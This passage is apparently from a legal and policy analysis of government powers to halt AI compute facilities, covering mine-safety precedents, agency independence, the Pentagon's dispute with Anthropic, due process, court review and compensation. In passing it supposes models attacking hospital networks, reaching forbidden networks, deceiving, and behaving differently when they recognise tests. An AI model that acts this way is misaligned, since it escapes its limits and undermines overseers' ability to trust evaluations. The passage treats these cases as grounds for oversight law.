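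The inspector decides how far the danger extends and orders everyone out of that area, except people such as those needed to fix the problem. The area stays closed until an inspector finds that the danger and its causes are gone.

The company has 30 days to appeal to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which is separate from MSHA. Neither the commission nor a court can suspend the order during the appeal. Reviewers also defer heavily to inspectors. In *Old Ben Coal* (1975), decided under an earlier version of the law, a federal appeals court said it had to uphold an inspector's decision unless there was evidence he had abused his discretion.

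Inspectors often use their powers to clear mines. Safety+Health's *MSHA crackdown yields thousands of citations* reports that inspectors issued about 200 withdrawal orders during targeted inspections of 111 mines from April to August 2010. That figure includes orders issued on grounds other than imminent danger, such as failing to fix a violation in time. MSHA's public listing of imminent-danger orders leaves out those later canceled, so it is harder to find out how often inspectors are wrong.

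The 2010 inspections followed an explosion that killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Inspectors had issued dozens of withdrawal orders there the year before. Each order dealt with one hazard, and the company could resume work once it had fixed that hazard. Somebody above the inspectors has to notice when a series of small problems shows that a company is dangerous.

### British prohibition notices

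Inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) have a similar power under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. An inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, which can take effect immediately. The notice must describe the risk, but the risk need not be imminent and the company need not have broken the law. Ignoring a notice is a crime that can lead to two years in prison.

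A company that receives a prohibition notice from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal. The notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. An American mine operator cannot ask for such a suspension. HSE inspectors serve well over a thousand prohibition notices in a typical year, and companies appeal against few of them.

One appeal reached the UK Supreme Court. In 2013 an inspector decided that corroded stairways and gratings on a Chevron oil platform in the North Sea were unsafe. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The court ruled for Chevron in 2018, holding that a tribunal may consider such evidence even if the inspector did not have it.

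This test is fairer than the American one, and it need not make inspectors timid. Canceling the notice meant only that there had been no serious risk, not that the inspector had been careless. A compute law could use the same test, since many alarms about AI will probably look different after a few weeks of investigation.

An inspector at a compute facility would have a harder job than one checking a rusty staircase. She could see that a logging server had failed or that a model had reached a forbidden network, but not whether a model was deceptive. Her mistakes would also be more expensive, since stopping a job on a quarter of the reference facility for 48 hours would cost about $15 million. It would be reasonable to let her stop one job for two days over problems she can see, and to leave bigger decisions to someone else.

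### What remains of agency independence

The usual American way to keep such decisions out of party politics was to create a commission whose members the President could fire only for a good reason. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in this way.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him and he must be able to fire them at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC members from being fired at will. Justice Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent agencies go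 back to 1887.

The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. A halt order is that kind of enforcement, so members of a new compute commission almost certainly could not be protected from removal. On the same day, the Court upheld this protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition," but a new AI agency would have no comparable tradition. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the Fed ruling as a narrow one about the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

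President Trump had already fired Christopher Hanson, one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners, in June 2025. He gave no cause, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After *Slaughter*, that protection looks unenforceable too. A commissioner who wants to keep the job now has a reason to consider the President's wishes before voting on whether to close a plant.

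A commission still has some advantages over a single official. The President can fire its members, but replacing them normally takes the Senate's consent, and the law on temporary appointments does not let him appoint acting members to most commissions. Congress can also require a quorum or a supermajority. On a five-member commission with three members from the President's party, an order requiring four votes would need at least one from the other party.

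These rules need careful drafting because the President can create vacancies. If the law required four-fifths of the *sitting* members, he could misuse the power more easily by firing the two from the other party and letting the remaining three decide. If it required four votes regardless of vacancies, he could delay a halt by firing two members, which would leave the commission unable to order one. The law could require four votes and let a judge order a short halt if the commission had too few members to act.

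The Court did not decide whether the President can directly fire lower officials appointed by a department head. The FRONTIER Act would create such an official, an under secretary for AI security appointed by the commerce secretary, according to Rep. Trahan's office. Protections for ordinary civil servants, probably including inspectors, may also face new challenges.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

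A 2026 dispute shows how officials can use a security power against an AI company during an argument about something else. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms barred using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

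On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic," even activity unrelated to the military. The formal paperwork followed on March 3 under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

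**The California case** concerned section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the federal district court in San Francisco ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also held that the government should have heard from the company before acting, because nothing showed the matter was urgent.

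The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an official who was also negotiating the contract, wrote after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close."

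In **the Washington case**, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, 2026. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the majority considered that a risk the law covered. They found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

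Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law.

The two courts disagreed about the government's motive. The California court's view is more convincing, at least for the February announcements. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and if the Pentagon had feared sabotage, it would be unlikely to have kept negotiating. It could have just bought its AI elsewhere, which Anthropic had offered to help it do.

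On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

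### If they had held a halt power

The designations cut Anthropic off from customers but left its computers running. Each of the seven candidates could have done something different that February if it had held a halt power.

A **President** could have stopped Anthropic's training the same afternoon. The company would have had trouble challenging the order in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act.

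Under the FRONTIER Act, a **cabinet secretary** would have needed an imminent catastrophic risk to order a halt. A dispute over contract terms is not such a risk, so the Act should have ruled out a halt. But a commerce secretary who claimed one anyway could have kept a provisional order in force for up to 45 days. During that time, Anthropic could have brought its constitutional claims about retaliation and the lack of a hearing, but not its argument that the facts did not fit the statute.

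A commission would have needed enough votes, and one member could have published a dissent. Agency staff would have been a weaker check. According to the California court's order, the NRC refused a request to use Claude the day after the President's announcement, citing a strict prohibition, and the Securities and Exchange Commission also told staff to remove it. Both agencies are supposedly independent. Complying with a purchasing ban is much less serious than signing a false safety finding, but their compliance suggests that staff rarely resist a public order from the President.

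An **inspector** would have had to describe a hazard at the site, and there was none. A **judge** would have asked for evidence, though some judges accept thin evidence when the government cites national security. The appeals court did so in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued and described Anthropic's possible loss as "relatively contained." Anthropic's **safety officer** would have had no reason to act.

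The ranking is almost the reverse for the danger of acting too late. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May 2026, a safety officer or an inspector with access to the company's alerts could have stopped the job that day. The President and his cabinet could not have known about it, and a judge can act only when somebody brings a case. But the safety officer would have had to delay their employer's work, and an inspector might have hesitated to interrupt a valuable training run over one strange event.

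Halting a facility wrongly or too late can do serious harm. The Pentagon took 91 days, from March 4 to June 3, to notify Anthropic of the designation, hear its objections and reject them. A wrongful halt of that length would cost billions of dollars at the reference facility, but a delay of even a few days in ordering a justified halt could do far more harm if a model were attacking hospitals.

### Four ways to combine them

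**Two officials must approve a halt order.** A second signature takes minutes if both officials are on call, and an official with a grudge would have to persuade somebody else. But two officials jointly recommended Hegseth's designation when both worked for him and he had already announced the result. The second signature should therefore come from outside the first official's department, and neither signer should be negotiating a contract with the company.

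The second person could be a judge, who could approve the order by telephone, as judges already do for some search warrants. But requiring two people to agree lets either one block an order. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where officials were already reluctant to order a shutdown, needing a second signature would have given them another reason to wait.

**An inspector should be able to halt work briefly, but a higher body must confirm the order for the halt to continue.** This is the best way to act quickly without committing the government to a long halt. Senior officials then only have to decide whether the halted work should resume, instead of ordering an expensive halt themselves. If they do nothing, the order should lapse automatically.

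The higher body might confirm every stop, as India's review committees of government officials seem inclined to do. Publishing how often it refuses would help outsiders judge whether this is happening. A political appointee could also pressure inspectors to issue repeated short stops, though the tiered trigger's 45-day total would limit that.

**The decision-maker must consult experts but can overrule them.** This arrangement suits AI because experts will often disagree, and if they had a veto, one cautious adviser could prevent an urgent halt. It also keeps one person clearly responsible. The Kill Switch Act takes this approach.

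Section 3252 also required consultation, and under Pentagon rules the risk assessment had to come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael instead. The designation still went ahead, but the court then had a clear violation to cite. A halt law should require the experts' written advice, and any dissent, to be attached to the order. In an emergency, the advice could follow within a day.

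**The legislature gets automatic notice.** Notice takes almost no time and lets the official's opponents ask questions while the halt is still in force. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a copy of each order and reports twice a year.

Section 3252 also required officials to notify congressional committees and discuss the milder measures they had considered. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters without that discussion, and Congress did not ask for more. The notice requirement would be a stronger check if an order lapsed when the discussion was missing.

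The tiered trigger can combine all four. An inspector or duty officer at the agency could issue the 48-hour stop on one job, and the operator's safety officer should have a legal duty to stop the job sooner. A commission could issue the 14-day order by four votes, with written advice from technical staff and notice to Congress the same day. Stopping a whole facility for up to 45 days could also require a judge's approval, either beforehand or within three days.

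If Congress instead gives the longer powers to the commerce secretary, as the FRONTIER Act does, a judge should also have to approve the 14-day order. The secretary would act faster than a commission but would have no colleagues who could vote against an order.

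## Hearings, court review and the end of an order

An order that takes effect immediately costs a company money before the company can argue its case. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take away property without "due process of law," which ordinarily means notice and some kind of hearing first. But for more than a century, courts have let officials act first in emergencies if a hearing follows. Both House bills of 2026 rely on that exception, and each leaves a gap in the procedures that follow an order.

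### When the hearing can wait

Judges usually use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. George Eldridge lost his Social Security disability benefits after officials reviewed written reports, and he argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed after weighing what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much a hearing would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of holding more hearings.

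A halt at the reference facility could cost the company $30 million a day, and a new regulator working from ambiguous signs could easily be wrong. Both facts favor a hearing before the order. But if a model is breaking into hospital networks, even a day's delay could kill people, so the balance favors an immediate order followed by a quick hearing. Officials should still call the developer first if they can, since a short call might reveal a false alarm.

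In the classic emergency case, *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that city inspectors could destroy food they considered rotten without a prior hearing. The warehouse company argued that there was no emergency because the food, 47 barrels of poultry, would keep for three months in cold storage. The Court left that judgment to lawmakers, but the owner could sue afterward and make the city prove that the food had been bad. An AI developer might make a similar argument about a model that it had already disconnected from the internet. A modern judge would probably take the argument more seriously, because it bears directly on how much harm could occur while waiting for a hearing.

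The nearest precedent for a compute halt is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981). The 1977 law at issue required federal officials to stop a surface mine immediately if a violation put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Congress wanted to prevent disasters like the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a coal-waste dam collapsed, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless.

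A lower court had blocked these orders because it considered the criteria too subjective, but the Supreme Court found them specific enough. One criterion was whether a rational person would risk exposure to the danger while waiting for the company to fix it. One company had suffered significant losses from three orders before getting them overturned on appeal. The Court treated those reversals as evidence that the appeals process worked, though it added that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result.

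An order halting a mine expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. The operator could ask for temporary relief at once, and officials had to answer within five days. The operator could challenge a refusal in court. The lower court had wanted an answer within 24 hours, but the justices accepted five days. Quoting an older case, they wrote that when only property is at stake, due process requires "at some stage an opportunity for a hearing and a judicial determination."

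### How long is too long?

*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) concerned a longer wait. A grand jury had charged James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, with making false statements, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation suspended him without a hearing. The law gave the agency 30 days to hold one and another 60 days to decide. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the 90-day limit but warned that an unjustified delay could become unconstitutional. It considered how much the delay harmed Mallen, the government's reasons for it and the likelihood that the suspension was a mistake.

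The grand jury's charge mattered because it meant an independent body had already found probable cause against Mallen. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order without any outside check, and a developer that applied for a hearing on the last permitted day might wait until day 40 for a ruling. That is less than half of Mallen's 90 days, but the risk of error is higher without an outside check. The secretary could make the wait easier to defend by getting a second opinion from an outside tester on the day of the order.

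The Kill Switch Act gives the homeland security secretary only five days to answer a request for reconsideration, the same limit as in *Hodel*. But the U.S. House text provides no hearing on the order itself, and if the secretary refused the request by not answering it, a court would have no explanation of why the secretary had rejected the company's evidence.

### Seeing the evidence

A hearing is of little use to a company that does not know the case against it. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, but neither he nor the committee showed Ralls the evidence.

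In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a right to know about the planned action, see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, though the government could withhold classified material. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the court held that it could still decide whether he had followed a fair procedure.

*Ralls* would bind the judges who heard challenges under either House bill, because both send cases to courts in Washington. It would fill a gap in the Kill Switch Act, which does not mention showing evidence to the company. The FRONTIER Act goes further than *Ralls* by requiring the secretary to hand over "all information" behind the order at the hearing, and the House text makes no exception for classified material. If a spy had supplied the warning, the secretary might have to reveal the warning to the developer or leave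 it out of the case. Congress could instead require an unclassified summary and let lawyers with security clearances see the rest.

### The wait for a judge

| | Surface mining law | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials must answer the company | Within 5 days of its request | Within 30 days of its request, so by day 40 | Within 5 days of its request, so by day 7 |
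| The company can challenge the facts in court | After officials refuse temporary relief | After a final order, which may come as late as day 45 | At once, or after officials answer |
| The order ends | Day 30, unless officials hold a hearing at or near the mine | Day 45, or 90 days after a final order | No date |

**The FRONTIER Act** would keep judges from considering the facts for up to 45 days. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days, but would have no deadline for ruling. If the developer sued on day 45, the schedule would be due by day 55. If the judge then took another 50 days to rule, the halt would have lasted 105 days and cost about $3.15 billion.

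The judge also could not pause the order while the case is pending on the usual ground that the developer would probably win. The bill allows a stay only if the court determines that the order is unlawful, which is the same question the court must decide in the case as a whole.

The most serious problem arises if the secretary never issues a final order. The provisional order would lapse by day 45, and no court could review whether the facts justified it. An official could stop a developer's work for six weeks and avoid judicial review by letting the order expire. The developer would have had a hearing, but not the "judicial determination" that the Court expected in *Hodel*.

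The bill makes an exception for constitutional claims, but only for a claim that the section itself, or the secretary's "structure or authority," violates the Constitution. A developer's claim that a particular order was retaliation for its public criticism might not qualify. Judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims from court, as *Ralls* shows, so the developer could well get a hearing even so. Congress should change the wording to "any constitutional claim."

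Disobeying a provisional order can also lead to prison. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government could not base a criminal conviction on a deportation order that the defendant never had a real chance to challenge in court. A developer's executive convicted of ignoring an unreviewed halt order would have a strong argument for the same protection.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for the D.C. Circuit to rule and no end date for the order, so a company could wait indefinitely. A realistic estimate is 205 days, the time between Anthropic receiving the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the same court ruling on it. A halt of that length would cost the reference facility about $6.2 billion. A company under an order could ask the court for a stay, but in April the judges refused to suspend Anthropic's designation.

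Congress could fix both bills by letting the company ask a district judge for a stay within days and requiring the judge to rule by a set deadline, such as 10 days. The judge could apply the adequate-evidence test at that stage and leave the harder technical questions for later. Banks already have a version of this remedy against temporary orders.

### Who can impose the fine

A company that defies an order may have a right to a jury trial before it must pay a fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases, and the Court reasoned that a fine meant to punish fraud resembled the penalties that juries had traditionally decided.

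On June 4, 2026, the Court limited the effects of that ruling by upholding, 8–1, the Federal Communications Commission's procedure for issuing fines. The agency had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders*. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the companies did not have to pay right away. If a company refuses to pay, the government has to sue, and the trial starts afresh. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) explains that the Constitution does not require a jury at the agency stage because the agency's findings are not conclusive.

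The FRONTIER Act should pass this test because the attorney general would have to go to court to collect the fines of $10 million a day. The developer could not argue in that case that a final order was wrong, so a jury would probably decide only whether the developer had disobeyed it. This limit seems defensible because a halt order prevents harm and resembles an injunction, which judges have long issued without juries.

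The Kill Switch Act is riskier because it lets the homeland security secretary "assess" up to $20 million a day after a hearing and does not guarantee a new trial if the company refuses to pay. The government could rely on *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court allowed an agency to fine employers for breaking new workplace safety rules without a jury. In *Jarkesy*, the Court distinguished that case but did not overrule it. Drafters could avoid the dispute by copying the communications law and letting the company wait for a full trial before paying.

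Either way, the fine might arrive years after the violation. To stop the machines the same day, the government would need a court injunction or officials who could shut them down themselves.

### The free speech argument

A developer could also argue that halting a model is censorship. Models produce text and images that people have a right to receive, and courts presume that a government order stopping speech in advance is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. Several courts have also treated computer code as speech.

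The argument would also affect how soon a court must review an order. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and prove its case there. If judges applied that rule to AI models, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without court review would almost certainly be unconstitutional. The more relaxed rule in *Hodel* would not apply, because it covers cases about property alone.

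The government would reply that the order targets what the model does, not what it expresses. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing a bookstore because people were using it for prostitution, even though the closure would also stop the sale of books. Halting a model that breaks into another company's servers would be similar. The government's argument is stronger for halting a training run, since an unfinished model has no audience. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output that way.

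The reply is weaker when the text itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided it. An order requiring the developer to block only the answers that give weapons instructions would be easier to defend in court than one halting the whole service.

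The government should win most cases where it ordered a halt because of hacking or loss of control. But it should lose if the real reason for the halt was a developer's public criticism, whether or not the model's own output counts as speech.

### Stopping only the dangerous work

A narrow order is easier to defend in court and does less damage. If the dangerous job uses a quarter of the reference facility, an order limited to that job costs $7.5 million a day and spares other tenants $22.5 million. The FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders, but neither House bill expressly protects unrelated tenants or essential services.

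A hospital that depends on the halted model is harder to protect. Officials could let the hospital switch to an earlier version or another company's model, but switching takes preparation, so the license should require the developer to practice it. If the model is attacking other systems, even a short delay in the halt for the hospital's sake may be too dangerous.

The developer should also have to preserve the weights and logs. Investigators need them to find out what happened, and the developer needs them to resume work or prove that the alarm was false. The Kill Switch Act requires preservation, but section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not, so a developer could delete an embarrassing log unless another law or the order itself prohibited it. The weights need strong security because a thief could run them elsewhere.

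### Proving the fix and restarting

The Kill Switch Act requires officials to verify that the company has obeyed the order, but not that it has fixed the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can apply to have an order lifted once it has met the order's conditions. If the secretary refuses, the developer can insist on another full answer only if it has new facts.

Some conditions are easy to check. An engineer can confirm within hours that a developer has closed a network connection or repaired its logging. It is much harder to show that a model will no longer misbehave. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly

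$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 percent, and lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean tests. Even at 0.1 percent, a model doing a million tasks a day could fail a thousand times a day. These figures also hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is doubtful for models that recognize tests. Restart conditions should therefore rely more on safeguards that inspectors can check, such as isolation and monitoring, than on a promise that the model has changed.

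The developer knows the system best but wants to restart. The official who signed the order may not want to admit that it was unnecessary. A separate government team or an outside tester should do the checking, and the developer should not choose the tester. The following clause is an illustration, with placeholder numbers, and does not come from any bill:

> (1) An order must name the jobs or models it stops and may stop other work only if the regulator cannot separate it from the danger. (2) The regulator must give essential services listed in the license up to 2 hours to switch systems, unless the delay could cause serious harm. (3) The tenant must preserve the weights and logs with no outside connection, and the operator must keep its own logs. (4) The order must state conditions for restarting that a tester can check. (5) When the tenant says it has met them, a tester chosen by neither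 the tenant nor the official who signed the order must report within 5 days on whether it has. (6) If the tester confirms the fix, the tenant may restart. If the tester is late or disagrees, the tenant may ask a judge to decide. (7) The order ends on its stated date unless the regulator renews it on current evidence.

Waiting for a decision under part (5) would cost up to $37.5 million for a job on a quarter of the facility. The FRONTIER Act allows 14 days for the same decision, which would cost $105 million. A regulator could shorten the wait by letting the tester begin during repairs and by allowing part of the job to restart first under close monitoring.

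Part (7) could let dangerous work resume because an official missed a deadline. That risk is worth accepting for a short order, since officials know the date in advance and only have to review the evidence again to renew. But the tiered trigger limits all orders based on the same facts to 45 days, and some repairs will take longer. The regulator should then have to ask a judge for an injunction, at a hearing where both sides can call witnesses. The existing order could continue for a few days while the judge decides.

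## Who pays for the lost time

A company that gets a halt order lifted can restart its machines, but under current US law it would usually bear the cost of the lost days itself, even if the alarm was false. In the table, a halt of the whole reference facility costs $30 million a day. The 45-day and 135-day rows match the time limits in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Length of halt | Rental value of the idle computing | Operator's costs that continue | Most the tenant could lose in sales |
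|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $210 million | $150 million | $960 million |
| 45 days | $1.35 billion | $960 million | $6.2 billion |
| 135 days | $4.05 billion | $2.9 billion | $18.5 billion |

The columns overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. The last column is an upper limit, based on Anthropic's best sales rate.

### Who loses money first

Who pays for the lost time depends on the contract between the operator and the tenant. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the machines, so it would pay $210 million for a week of idle chips. Other contracts suspend the rent when the operator can't supply the computing. The operator would have no income from the site but would still owe its lenders. If it had borrowed 70 percent of the $40 billion construction cost at 10 percent interest, it would owe about $345 million in interest over 45 days.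 The lenders would lose money only if the operator defaulted.

Courts normally excuse a company from a contract that a government order makes illegal to perform, unless the company's own misconduct led to the order. The Defense Production Act goes further and protects companies from damages for obeying orders under it. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor section 8 of the FRONTIER Act includes similar protection, so an operator and its tenant could spend years arguing over which of them caused a halt.

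Insurance probably wouldn't pay for much of the lost time. Standard business interruption policies cover losses that follow physical damage to property, and most US courts rejected claims under them for Covid-19 closures. An operator would need a special policy for regulatory shutdowns, and an insurer with no record of past halts would have trouble pricing one.

Customers often get only a credit toward future bills when a cloud service fails. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises companies to consider shutdowns in their contracts with AI vendors before a law requires it.

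### When a halt counts as a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Companies can sue for it in the Court of Federal Claims. They have a much better chance if officials physically took the property than if officials only restricted its use.

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a physical taking, even though the visits were short. Judges usually assess restrictions on use with the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

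Judging by two wartime cases, the government would probably not owe a facility compensation for a halt order. In 1943 the government seized a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later made it compensate the owner. In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work. The Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the gold mines nothing, because officials had never taken possession of them. An order to switch off chips is much more like the gold mine order, but the coal mine case would apply if officials ran the reference facility themselves.

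Under *Penn Central*, the company would have to show a severe loss relative to the value of its whole property. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most of these claims, held that an 18 percent loss was not enough. The loss from the 135-day halt would be about 10 percent of what the reference facility cost to build. At $30 million a day, a halt would have to last 22 months for the loss to reach 50 percent.

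Temporary restrictions are especially hard to challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. But the Court suggested that judges should be skeptical of bans lasting more than a year. An AI operator could fairly answer that a chip, unlike land, permanently loses part of its useful life during a halt. If that life is five years, a 135-day halt uses up 7 percent of it.

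*Rose Acre Farms* (2009) is probably the closest health and safety case. After officials traced salmonella to some of the company's farms, the Agriculture Department barred it from selling eggs from those farms fresh for about two years. Rose Acre could still sell them for pasteurizing at a lower price. A trial judge awarded it more than $5 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed because the eggs had lost only about a tenth of their value and the restrictions protected public health. An order against one model would leave the operator in a similar position, since it could rent the chips out for other work.

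The tenant's claim could be even weaker. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the government bought a steel company's entire output, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the customer's contract. If a halt order named only the operator, the government could argue that it had not taken the tenant's contract for computing either.

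### Nuisance and necessity

The government has two further defenses. One is that nobody has a right to use property in a way that seriously harms others, so stopping a nuisance takes nothing from the owner. This should defeat a claim for compensation if the halted model was attacking hospitals. It is less convincing if the government halted a training run that hadn't harmed anyone and might never have.

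The other defense is public necessity. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), oil companies wanted payment for terminals in Manila that the US Army had destroyed in 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The Army had paid for the fuel and equipment it used, but the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for the terminals. The Federal Circuit later limited this defense in *TrinCo Investment v. United States* (2013), after the Forest Service burned a company's timber while fighting wildfires, by requiring the government to show an actual emergency and an imminent danger. A halt that met the FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" trigger might well qualify, but an order based on a broken logging server probably would not.

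### What a license gives up

Accepting a license weakens a company's claim for compensation because the company knows in advance that officials may stop its work. Two banking cases illustrate this. In *California Housing Securities* (1992), the Federal Circuit rejected a claim by the owner of a savings association even though regulators had physically taken over the business and its offices, because the owner of such a heavily regulated business had never had the right to keep regulators out. In *Golden Pacific Bancorp* (1994), the owner of a closed New York bank argued that the bank had been solvent. The court held that the owner could not reasonably have expected to be free of the regulators' power to close it.

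A compute license that described the halt power, its trigger and its time limits would give the government the same argument. Companies that built their data centers before the law passed would have a better claim than those that built afterward. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about trade secrets that Monsanto had given regulators to get its pesticides approved. The company had no claim over data submitted after the law explained how officials could use it, but it might have one over data submitted under an earlier promise of confidentiality.

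Congress could not use a license to avoid every claim for compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make raisin growers give up part of their crop without payment as a condition of selling the rest. Routine inspections should not require compensation. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Supreme Court Finds Fifth Amendment Taking in State Regulation*, the *Cedar Point* majority dismissed worries about safety inspections because access is typically a condition of a permit, license or registration.

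### When the order was a mistake

A company is not entitled to payment just because the government ordered a halt by mistake. In 1986 the Army Corps of Engineers ordered a Virginia developer to stop filling wetlands, and a court later found that the Corps had not properly established its authority. The Federal Circuit still rejected the developer's takings claim in *Tabb Lakes v. United States* (1993). A negligence suit would be no easier to win, because federal law bars damages for officials' discretionary decisions.

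The best precedent for a wrongly halted company is the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). Landlords sought compensation for the federal Covid-19 eviction ban, which the Supreme Court had found was almost certainly unauthorized. The Federal Circuit held 2–1 that they could sue. It reasoned that the health agency had acted within its normal duties, on a good-faith reading of the law, and that Congress had not prohibited the ban. It also treated the ban as a physical taking because landlords had to keep housing tenants who did not pay.

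Judge Dyk dissented, arguing that officials acting without authority cannot commit public money and that the landlords' only remedy was a court order stopping the ban. He warned that the government might owe more than $50 billion. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), an article from a trade group that had backed the suit, reports that the full court voted 7–3 in June 2025 not to rehear the case. The government let its deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass that November, and the case was due to return to the trial court, which would set damages.

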